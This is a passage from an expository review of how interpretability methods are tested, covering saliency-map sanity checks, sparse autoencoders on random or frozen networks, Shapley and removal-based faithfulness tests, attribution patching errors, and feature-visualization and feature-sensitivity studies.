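*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that, on images, methods that leave the gradient unmodified are sensitive to random weights. But it notes that random weights may make the network's output less smooth, which adds noise to the gradient, so some of the change in a map could come from this noise rather than from losing what the network learned. Its results also differed between text and images, so a method's behaviour on images may not predict its behaviour on text.

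Hedström and others proposed two revised tests in 2024. One averages the maps over several noisy copies of the input, so that noise affects the comparison less. The other measures how much more complex a map becomes when the whole network is random, so it doesn't require choosing a measure of similarity between maps. Passing a revised test is more informative than passing the original, but it doesn't show that the map is correct. A clear failure is still strong evidence against a map, because a map that stays the same while the network's preference changes cannot explain that preference.

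### Dictionaries trained on random transformers

The same test for SAEs is to train them on the activations of a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using several Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared SAEs for the trained models with SAEs for the same models before training, and with SAEs for models whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size.

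Heap and colleagues mainly used an automated interpretability score. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it. The model is then shown texts with certain tokens marked and judges, from the description alone, whether those tokens activate the feature. In many cases, especially in the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. As a control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector. The scores then fell to near chance, so the measure does not give high scores to all features.

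SAEs trained on random networks seem to pick up mostly the tokens themselves. A random network still turns the same token into the same vector, so an SAE can easily learn a feature for one word. In an untrained Pythia model, one feature responded to "trainers" and another to "papers", and a language model can describe such features with little trouble. Random weights can also preserve superposition already present in the input. If we multiplied the three feature directions A, B and C from the earlier example by a random matrix, each feature would normally still have its own direction, and a dictionary could still find it.

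Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some features that responded to many different tokens were still easy to describe. In random models, most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. So the SAEs had found something that depended on training, but the average interpretability score didn't show it.

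The scores are not always similar, either. The gap between trained and random models was larger in small Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. SAEs also found considerably more meaningful structure in models trained on chess than in random ones.

### Dictionaries with frozen parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the dictionary instead of the network. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B but kept part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. This tests whether an SAE needs to learn good features to score well, not whether its features depend on what the network has learned.

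The table shows results for one type of SAE in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. "Probing" measures how well a single feature can identify a concept, such as the language of a text, where guessing scores 0.5. "Editing" measures whether changing feature activations can make the model say Paris is in Japan without also changing the language it says people speak there.

| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
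|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Feature directions frozen at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Feature directions kept near random ones | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder weights frozen at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On interpretability, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the best partly frozen one 0.87. No single frozen version does as well as the trained SAE on everything. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their frozen versions match trained SAEs, citing 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, but these figures come from different frozen versions. Across several layers, models and types of SAE, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing, 20 of 30 for editing and all 30 for variance explained. The frozen versions therefore do not fully match trained SAEs, but the gaps are smaller than one would expect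 if these scores depended heavily on finding the right features.

The frozen versions are also less random than they sound. When the feature directions are frozen, the encoder can still learn when each feature should be active. Directions that are "near random" must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but they can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, almost every feature is nearly perpendicular to a given random starting point, so a direction could move to a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces 0.6 to about 0.31, the scores were 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing, so freedom to move can explain only part of the high scores.

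Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs can find features known in advance. They built artificial 100-dimensional activations by summing features from a list of 3,200, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features on each input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the others recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones, although all four explained about 71% of the variance.

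This experiment is more informative about SAEs themselves than the frozen versions are, because the correct features are known. It shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong features. But the artificial features occur independently, whereas real ones are likely to be correlated, and the results varied greatly with the type of SAE. TopK's advantage on the artificial data did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions remained competitive with the trained one.

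The evidence against the common metrics is therefore stronger than the evidence against SAEs. A dictionary can have good reconstruction and a high average interpretability score without having found what the network learned. Both groups present their results as criticism of evaluation, not as proof that SAEs fail. The results also do not undermine the evidence from experiments that change a model's answer in a specific, predicted way, such as the swap from Austin to Sacramento. Researchers should still run a frozen dictionary on the same task to see how much of that success requires learned features. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders, the kind of dictionary used in the Austin-to-Sacramento experiment.

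### What would settle the matter

Researchers need to test heatmap methods on networks for which they know what the heatmap should highlight. They could train a network to label images containing two objects by the first object, then retrain only its upper layers to label them by the second. An accurate method would then highlight the second object instead of the first. A method that ignores the upper layers would keep highlighting the first, and random noise would highlight neither. Such a test could detect both the failures that Sixt and colleagues found and the useless maps that pass the original test.

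For dictionaries, Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks, and Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions on the same data, with several random starts. A more decisive experiment would combine these comparisons with a language model built to contain known features, including rare and correlated ones. If SAEs recovered those features from the trained model, but frozen SAEs and SAEs trained on a random copy did not, the result would be hard to attribute to the tokens or the size of the dictionary.

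## Do the scores predict what happens when something is removed?

In the small network, setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 1. Setting x2 to zero lowers it by 2, and so does setting both to zero. No set of gradient or LRP scores for this input matches the separate losses of 1 and 2, so using those scores to predict the effects of removal would lead to mistakes.

### Why adding up to the output is not enough

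Adding up the scores of several inputs is the natural way to predict the effect of removing them together. No scores for the small network can predict every removal this way, because half of its output depends on both inputs and disappears if either is removed. Twenty inputs can be removed in more than a million combinations, and 20 scores can predict the effects of all of them only if no inputs interact in this way.

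Shapley values, the scores that the Shapley–Shubik method produces, are a compromise. If v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present, the Shapley value of input i is

φ_i = average over all orders of [v(inputs before i, and i) − v(inputs before i)]

For the small network, these are the scores given earlier, 0.5 for x1 and 1.5 for x2. Half of the output requires both inputs, and the scores split that half equally between x1 and x2.

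The table compares predicted and actual losses, using (0, 0) as the baseline. The last two columns show the correlation between predicted and actual losses, and the sum of squared errors.

| Scores | Remove x1 | Remove x2 | Remove both | Correlation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | 1 | 2 | 2 | | |
| Integrated Gradients, basic LRP | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
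| Separate removals | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Positive-only LRP | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.00 | 1.89 |

Shapley values have the smallest squared error, but Integrated Gradients has a perfect correlation even though it assigns no effect to x1. This matters because a common measure of faithfulness, which *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) calls fidelity, is this kind of correlation between summed scores and output changes.

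SHAP is a widely used family of methods that compute or approximate Shapley values. Its results depend on how we define an absent input. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three definitions, which give different answers even in the small network. Suppose the data again consist of (1, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2), equally common, and we want to explain the output at (2, 1).

| What replaces an absent input | x1 | x2 | Sum |
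|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Values from the data, ignoring the inputs that are present | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.25 |
| Values from data points that match the inputs that are present | 0.375 | −0.625 | −0.25 |

The scores in the last two rows add up to −0.25 because the average output over the data is 2.25. The last definition avoids unrealistic combinations of inputs, but for photographs it requires knowing the probability of every possible way to fill in the hidden part of an image.

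### Pixel flipping, deletion and insertion

Most tests on images check only the order of the scores. In pixel flipping, the experimenter replaces pixels in order from highest score to lowest and records how the output falls. Deletion curves work the same way, often with patches instead of pixels. A faster fall gives a smaller area under the curve, which counts as better. Insertion curves start from an empty image and restore the highest-scoring parts first, so a larger area is better.

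In the small network, deleting x2 first takes the output from 2 to 0. Deleting x1 first takes it to 1, and then deleting x2 takes it to 0. Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and removing each input separately all rank x2 first, so this test cannot distinguish them. The positive-only LRP rule does worse.

The main objection to testing scores by removing pixels is that a photograph with thousands of grey pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is strange, not because the missing pixels mattered. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to recognize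 the class was still there.

The size of the problem also depends on the architecture. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that removing random patches changed a ResNet-50's predictions sooner than a vision transformer's. A deletion test could therefore give equally good maps different scores on the two networks.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"):

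1. Score the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring fraction of each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal. A better map should leave less for the new network to learn from, so lower accuracy is better.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* tested 18 variants of scoring methods on three collections of photographs, repeating each training run five times. Maps from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than removing pixels at random, at every level of removal from 10% to 90%. SmoothGrad did not beat random removal either. But squaring the noisy gradients before averaging them, or using their variance (VarGrad), did far better than random.

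Other groups also found that Integrated Gradients did poorly. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that when pixels were removed from small CIFAR-10 images according to scores from Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation or a version of SHAP, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that Integrated Gradients did poorly on ROAR despite satisfying completeness, while Grad-CAM was among the best methods.

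Part of the reason seems to be where the removed pixels are. Hooker and colleagues observed that the methods that scored best removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. Neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information, so a new network can often use the pixels around scattered gaps instead. The plain gradient might correctly identify the pixels the original network is sensitive to and still score badly on ROAR.

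The new network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If a map removes exactly the pixels of a bird, it leaves a bird-shaped hole. This might help explain how a map can do worse than random removal, since a random pattern of holes gives no clue to the class.

ROAR may also favour smooth maps. When the 2021 comparison on CIFAR-10 smoothed one method's maps, that method's result improved to match the best ones. Smoothing cannot add information about the network, because of the data processing inequality, which *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) applies to this kind of test. The result might have improved because smoothing removed noise that hid useful information, or just because it made ROAR remove pixels in larger clumps, and ROAR results don't show which explanation is right.

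The most serious objection is that ROAR never tests the network that the map explains. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR therefore indicates how well a method finds the important features of the dataset. An experiment by Hooker and colleagues illustrates this, although they present it as support for ROAR. They made artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label, and tested a ranking that put the other 12 first. The original linear model quickly lost accuracy as those 12 were replaced, but retrained models lost none until the informative features started being replaced too.

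Hooker and colleagues conclude that ROAR correctly identified a bad ranking. But the formula for their data adds the same source of noise, in different amounts, to all 16 features, so a linear model can use the 12 features to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other 4. The original model probably did depend on those 12, so the test without retraining gave the correct result for that model, and ROAR gave the correct result for the data.

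ROAD ("remove and debias"), which Rong and others proposed in 2022, tests the original network, the one the scores describe, and saves the computation needed for retraining. It fills each gap with a noisy average of the surrounding pixels, which makes the altered image less strange and the shape of the gap harder to see. But if the surrounding pixels predict the missing ones well, filling the gap also restores some of the information the test was supposed to remove.

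### Rankings on breast MRI scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen tested how much these choices matter. They used a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and computed deletion curves on 116 test scans. They replaced patches with a black or white value outside the normal range or with the darkest value in the scan. They also used attention masking, which removes a patch from the transformer's computation. The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for four of the methods they compared and for a random order.

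| Method | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the methods do about as well as a random order, though HiResCAM looks slightly worse. With attention masking, every method in the table clearly beats the random order. The two best methods swap places between columns, but the differences between them are well within the statistical uncertainty. The replacement value therefore affects whether the test can detect a good map more than it affects which map ranks first.

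The target class had a larger effect on the ranking. Grad-CAM normally explains one class, but Poolpol and colleagues also averaged its maps over all three classes to compare it fairly with methods whose maps are the same for every class. Averaging raised its area under attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475 and moved it from joint best to worst among the methods, excluding the random order. The averaging also ignored the signs of the gradients, so removing the target class may not explain the whole change.

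Poolpol and colleagues name two more choices that affect such tests, but they did not vary either one. The first is granularity, or how much the experimenter removes at a time. Removing a single pixel may do nothing when its neighbours show the same thing, while removing a whole patch can hide a lesion. The second is whether the curve follows the predicted class or the true one. This could matter a lot here because the classifier's accuracy was only 0.57, so the predicted and true classes differed for 43% of the test scans.

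### What completeness cannot guarantee

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that scores from complete and linear methods, which include Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can be no better than random guessing at distinguishing between two kinds of model behaviour near an input. The theorem assumes that the model could be any function from a moderately rich class, and that the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question.

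A single input is enough to see why. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 2, and there are two possible models:

A(x) = ReLU(x)
B(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1)

Both functions output 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 2 for each. But A rises as x goes above 2, while B falls, so the score alone doesn't show whether a small increase in x would raise or lower the output. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have the same problem with many inputs if the model adds up one such function per input, because each score depends only on that function's values at the input and the baseline.

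The theorem shows that completeness and linearity alone are no reason to trust the scores for questions about local changes. Sarpong and Commey describe it more broadly, as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. But it does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete and correctly gives 1 for A and −1 for B. It also does not cover removal all the way to the baseline, for which the score of 2 is correct in both models. And because it describes what can happen somewhere in a class of models, it does not show that Integrated Gradients is useless on a typical trained network.

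Running the model is often a simpler way to answer such questions. To find out whether raising x by 0.5 would raise the output, one can run the models at x = 2.5, where A gives 2.5 and B gives 1.5. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once a task is defined concretely, evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than more complex attribution methods. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested their horse classifier this way to check whether it relied on the source tag. But they first needed heatmaps to suspect the tag, because nobody could test every combination of pixels.

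### Errors in attribution patching

Inside a network, activation patching gives the actual effect of replacing an activation, and attribution patching estimates it from the slope. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the source of the estimate's errors. If δ is the change in the activation, g the gradient and H the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes, then

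effect ≈ g · δ + ½ · δᵀHδ

Attribution patching uses only the first term. Computing the second term takes just one more backward pass, because a program can compute the product of H and δ without computing all of H. Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the second term by the size of the first to get a reliability score. A value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

Suppose the output is 1 − e^(−a), which rises and then levels off. Raising a from 0 to 0.5 raises the output by 0.39. The slope alone predicts 0.5, and adding the second-order correction gives 0.38. Raising a from 0 to 3 raises the output by 0.95, but the slope predicts 3 and the corrected estimate is −1.5, which is even further off. Splitting this change into three equal steps and recalculating both terms at the start of each gives an estimate of 0.75.

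Zhang and Wang found that the error in the estimates comes mainly from the network above the patched neuron, not from the curve of the neuron's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting only for the neuron's curvature made the estimates much worse.

The table shows errors for attention heads as a percentage of the range of true effects, averaged over the five heads with the largest effects. In the name task, which was also used to test RelP, the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names.

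| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated Gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too expensive |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Too expensive |

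The correction works very well for names in GPT-2 and Llama, but it overshoots in Pythia-410M, as in the example above. On factual questions, large errors remain even with five steps. The method also assumes that the output changes smoothly. In the small network, a one-step correction would not change the estimate for x1, because the slope and second derivative there are both 0. Taking several steps would help, since the slope becomes 1 once x1 falls below x2.

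The reliability score may be the more useful result in practice, because researchers can use it to decide where to run the exact test. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and most of those were false alarms, but researchers still need not patch the other 60% one by one.

Zhang and Wang also tested GIM, Edin and colleagues' method, which flattens attention weights. It was less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons, although it had done best on a benchmark for finding connections between components. A method can be good at finding a set of connections that together perform a task without being good at predicting the effect of one head.

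### SHAP scores for dictionary features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied a similar test to dictionary features. They took the 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder on one layer of GPT-2 Small and trained two small classifiers, called probes, on those features to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones. They used SHAP and gradient methods to score each feature's contribution to a probe's answer. They then steered GPT-2 by increasing one feature at a time and measured how this changed the probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

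For the 116 features tested, the size of the SHAP score had a modest but statistically significant rank correlation with the size of the steering effect, 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network probe. The sign of the score did not predict whether steering made GPT-2 more positive or more negative. In the neural network probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of gradient times input agreed with one another much better, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80, so several methods can agree on a ranking that poorly predicts the effects of steering.

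SHAP may not be responsible for all of this. The scores explain the probe, while steering tests GPT-2, and a probe can use information that does not affect GPT-2's next-word prediction. Even a perfect explanation of the probe could therefore fail the steering test.

Averaging the scores this way also makes their signs almost meaningless. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its average activation on 2,000 test sentences and its average on 100 background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is mostly due to chance. A feature with a weight of 2 and an average activation of 1.1 on the test sentences scores 0.2 if its background average is 1.0, and −0.2 if it is 1.2. The signs of the probe's weights don't depend on this difference, and they did predict the direction of steering, with a correlation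 of 0.41.

SHAP scores for individual sentences predicted direction somewhat better than the averages did, but the correlations were only 0.09 to 0.14 among active features. Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP could usually identify the features whose activation had changed, scoring 0.79 where chance is 0.5. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, SHAP scored 0.52. They suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect.

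### A fairer removal test

A better experiment would train a network from the start on images with patches missing in many arrangements, including large connected areas like those that saliency maps highlight. Researchers could then compute maps for this network and test them on it without training a second network, because the altered images would resemble the ones it was trained on.

The scores should predict the size of each effect, not just the order, for single patches, pairs and larger groups that the researchers choose without looking at the maps. A useful comparison would be a simple method that removes patches directly, using the same amount of compute. If Integrated Gradients or LRP still did no better than a random map, unfamiliar images and retraining could not explain the failure. If they predicted single removals well but pairs badly, the likely cause would be interactions between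 inputs, which a list of separate scores cannot represent.

For dictionary features, the scores and the effects of removal need to be measured on the same output of the same model. Researchers could compute SHAP scores for GPT-2's own preference between two words, remove each feature on the same sentences, and include a random sample of low-scoring features. That would show whether the weak correlations come from SHAP or from the difference between GPT-2 and the probe.

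## Do a unit's strongest examples show how it treats ordinary inputs?

In the small network, someone who saw only the best permitted input for h2, (1, 0), would wrongly conclude that the neuron detects x1. Any method that describes a unit by the inputs that activate it most can lead to the same mistake, whether researchers optimize those inputs or pick them from a dataset. Strong activations can also be rare, as they were for the curve detector that Cammarata and colleagues studied most closely.

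### Comparing optimized images with photographs, layer by layer

If an optimized image of a cat shows what makes a network recognize cats, it should activate the network in much the same way as photographs of cats do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* on an ordinary InceptionV1, using Olah and colleagues' method to make images for its output classes. Output units suit the test because training specifies what each one should respond to, which it doesn't do for hidden units.

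For each layer, the test works as follows:

1. Record all the layer's activations for two images and compute the rank correlation between them.
2. Average this correlation over pairs of photographs from the same class. This is the upper reference line, the most one can expect from a good optimized image.
3. Average it over pairs of photographs from different classes. This is the lower reference line, the similarity of unrelated images.
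4. Compare optimized images with photographs of their own class, and rescale the result so that the lower line is 0 and the upper line is 1.

Suppose the correlation is 0.5 within a class, 0.3 between classes and 0.35 for the optimized images. The rescaled score is then (0.35 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.25.

Comparing every pair of photographs in every layer would have taken about 1,800 years of computing. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used ten random classes, ten optimized images per class, and a sample of the pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

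The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, meaning that an optimized image of a cat resembled photographs of cats about as little as a photograph of an aeroplane would. It rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Differences in colour or texture in the early layers would matter little, but Olah and colleagues had described later layers as responding to parts of objects, and a good image of a cat should share those parts with a photograph.

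Moderate unfamiliarity cannot explain why the network treats optimized images differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the reference lines with photographs from two other collections. One was a newer version of ImageNet, on which standard classifiers lose 10% to 15% accuracy, and the other contained only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class from these collections still resembled each other much more than optimized images resembled ImageNet photographs. However, optimized images may be far more unusual than the photographs in either collection.

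The test by Geirhos and colleagues supports a somewhat weaker claim than their conclusion that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. Photographs of cats may resemble each other partly because they share sofas and carpets, which an optimized image should leave out. The comparison also seems to depend on position, since the largest layer contributes 802,816 values, one for each channel at each place in the image. An optimized image with eyes and fur scattered across it could therefore score badly even if it activated the right channels. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much this matters. Still, a score near 0 so far into the network is strong evidence that the optimized image does not show normal processing.

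The result covers only output units, in one network and with one visualization method. An image could also pass the test and still mislead, for example if a unit responds to grass and its optimized image shows a realistic cow on grass. The photographs that activate a unit most would pass easily, simply because they are photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its accuracy barely changes.

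### What a maximum reveals about the rest of a function

Suppose we know which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those two values are. If we predict their midpoint for every other input, our error is never more than half the difference between them. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for most kinds of function, no rule can guarantee a smaller error.

Two small functions show why. Let x run from 0 to 1:

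f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)
g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The functions f and g both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. But f stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises, while g reaches 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5 their values are 0 and 1, so any prediction based only on the extremes is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Both functions are small ReLU networks, so knowing that a unit belongs to a neural network does not help.

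| What one knows about the function | What its highest and lowest points guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is a neural network, trained or not | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It consists of straight pieces, or never changes direction | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It is convex, so it never curves downward | Errors of a quarter of the range remain possible |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | Useful predictions only if the limit is small |
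| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | In some cases, nothing better than the midpoint |
| It is a straight line in one input, or constant | Exact predictions |

In the example, a slope limit of 1 would leave only the straight line from 0 to 1, but a limit of 2 allows both f and g.

The inputs that maximize and minimize a weighted sum may not be enough to identify it. If x1 and x2 both run from 0 to 1, the functions x1 and 1 − x2 both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. The neuron h2 also reaches its maximum and minimum at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so those two inputs cannot distinguish it from either function. Limiting the input's length instead of each coordinate's range can help. For h2, searching under that limit gave (0.71, −0.71), which is proportional to the neuron's weights.

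These worst-case results show that, for almost any unit, another function with the same extremes would make the prediction wrong. They don't show that training often produces such a function. Geirhos and colleagues note that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but leave open how common such functions are. The same reasoning applies to a short list of top photographs, because functions can agree at five or ten peaks and differ elsewhere.

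They also found preliminary evidence that simpler units are easier to interpret. For 84 units in InceptionV1, they measured how sharply the gradient turned in the first steps of optimization. Units whose gradient turned less tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. A measure of how far the whole optimization path departed from a straight line showed no such relation.

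### Can people predict a unit's response?

We can't tell from the theory how misleading typical units are, so experiments with people are needed. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports two, with 10 and 23 participants. In the first, participants saw some images that activated an InceptionV1 channel very strongly and others that activated it very weakly, and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The example images were either optimized or natural.

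Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) gave 323 crowdworkers and two experts a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a square part of each. They placed the square to lower the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more.

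| Example images shown | Choosing the strongly activating photograph | Choosing the less harmful covering |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 82% | 67% |
| Natural | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | Close to chance | 60% |
| Chance | 50% | 50% |

Optimized images clearly helped in the first task, but natural ones helped more. Correct answers also came about 3.7 seconds faster with natural images. The gap was larger in the second experiment, where participants were correct 72% of the time with optimized images and 91% with natural ones. Participants who knew image networks well did no better than others, and choosing channels that looked easy to interpret made no significant difference.

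One objection is that natural examples have an unfair advantage because they resemble the test photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units respond to natural inputs. That is reasonable, but their test photographs also came from the extremes of each channel's range. The high scores show that top examples help people recognize other extreme examples, and they provide little evidence about the moderate activations in between.

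The covering task comes closer to testing whether people know what causes an activation. Seeing optimized images raised accuracy in this task by only about seven percentage points over seeing no examples. A simple rule of keeping the photograph's main object visible was right 63% of the time without any information about the unit. The two experts, who had designed the task, did only slightly better than the crowdworkers. The square had a fixed size, so it could not always isolate the part that mattered, and people did better when the two coverings differed more in their effects. But these limits applied equally to every type of example image, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no advantage for the optimized images, which supposedly show what causes an activation.

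Both experiments tested Olah and colleagues' method on one network, and images from newer methods may do better, as MACO's did in Fel and colleagues' study. Better networks alone do not seem to solve the problem. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared a range of vision models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) and found that larger models, more data, and different architectures or training schemes did not make individual units easier to interpret.

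Feature visualization can be defended as a way to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means. Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for exploration but not for confirmation, and always alongside other methods, including examples from the dataset. The work on curve detectors followed this pattern, using drawn curves and hand-set weights for confirmation. The experiments with people show that an optimized image that looks informative may add little to what photographs already provide, but they don't directly measure how often optimized images suggest good hypotheses that photographs would have missed.

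### Dictionary features that miss similar text

The experiments above interpret single units. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* acknowledges that this assumes each feature corresponds to one unit. Sparse dictionary methods drop that assumption, but researchers still name most dictionary features by reading the texts that activate them most. Even if those texts are all harmful requests, the feature may stay inactive on most other harmful requests, in which case calling it a detector of harmful requests would be misleading.

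In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts that activated it, including the ten that activated it most strongly. They then asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar texts, without describing the feature to it, because a bad description could have spoiled the test. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it.

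They applied this to an SAE with a million features, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well. Of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, only 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (about 2%) on a fifth or fewer. But the top examples for these features did not show that they would be inactive so often.

A low score might mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written unsuitable texts. To check this, human judges compared texts with a feature's known examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

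The main weakness is the selection of features. Tian and colleagues left out features that had fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and those that often became inactive when the text was shortened. This removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs. The results cover the more common and probably simpler features, and the rest could be less reliable.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features on each input. They measured sensitivity, meaning how reliably a feature stays active when a text is paraphrased. In GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features, those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, from 0.645 to 0.497. Changing the size of the dictionary had almost no effect. Reconstruction accuracy, the usual measure of quality, improved as k rose,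 even though the rare features became less dependable.

The cause seems to be competition at the cutoff. Suppose k is 2 and three features score 5, 2.02 and 2.00. The first two are active. If a paraphrase changes the scores to 5, 1.99 and 2.01, the third feature replaces the second, although both scores have hardly changed. Larger values of k put the cutoff where scores are closer together. The active features nearest the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

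Tian and colleagues found a different pattern in Gemma's SAEs, where average sensitivity fell with dictionary size and rose slightly with the number of active features. Those SAEs use JumpReLU, which compares each feature with its own threshold instead of with other features. This fits the idea that crowding at the cutoff is specific to TopK, though the two studies also measured sensitivity differently.

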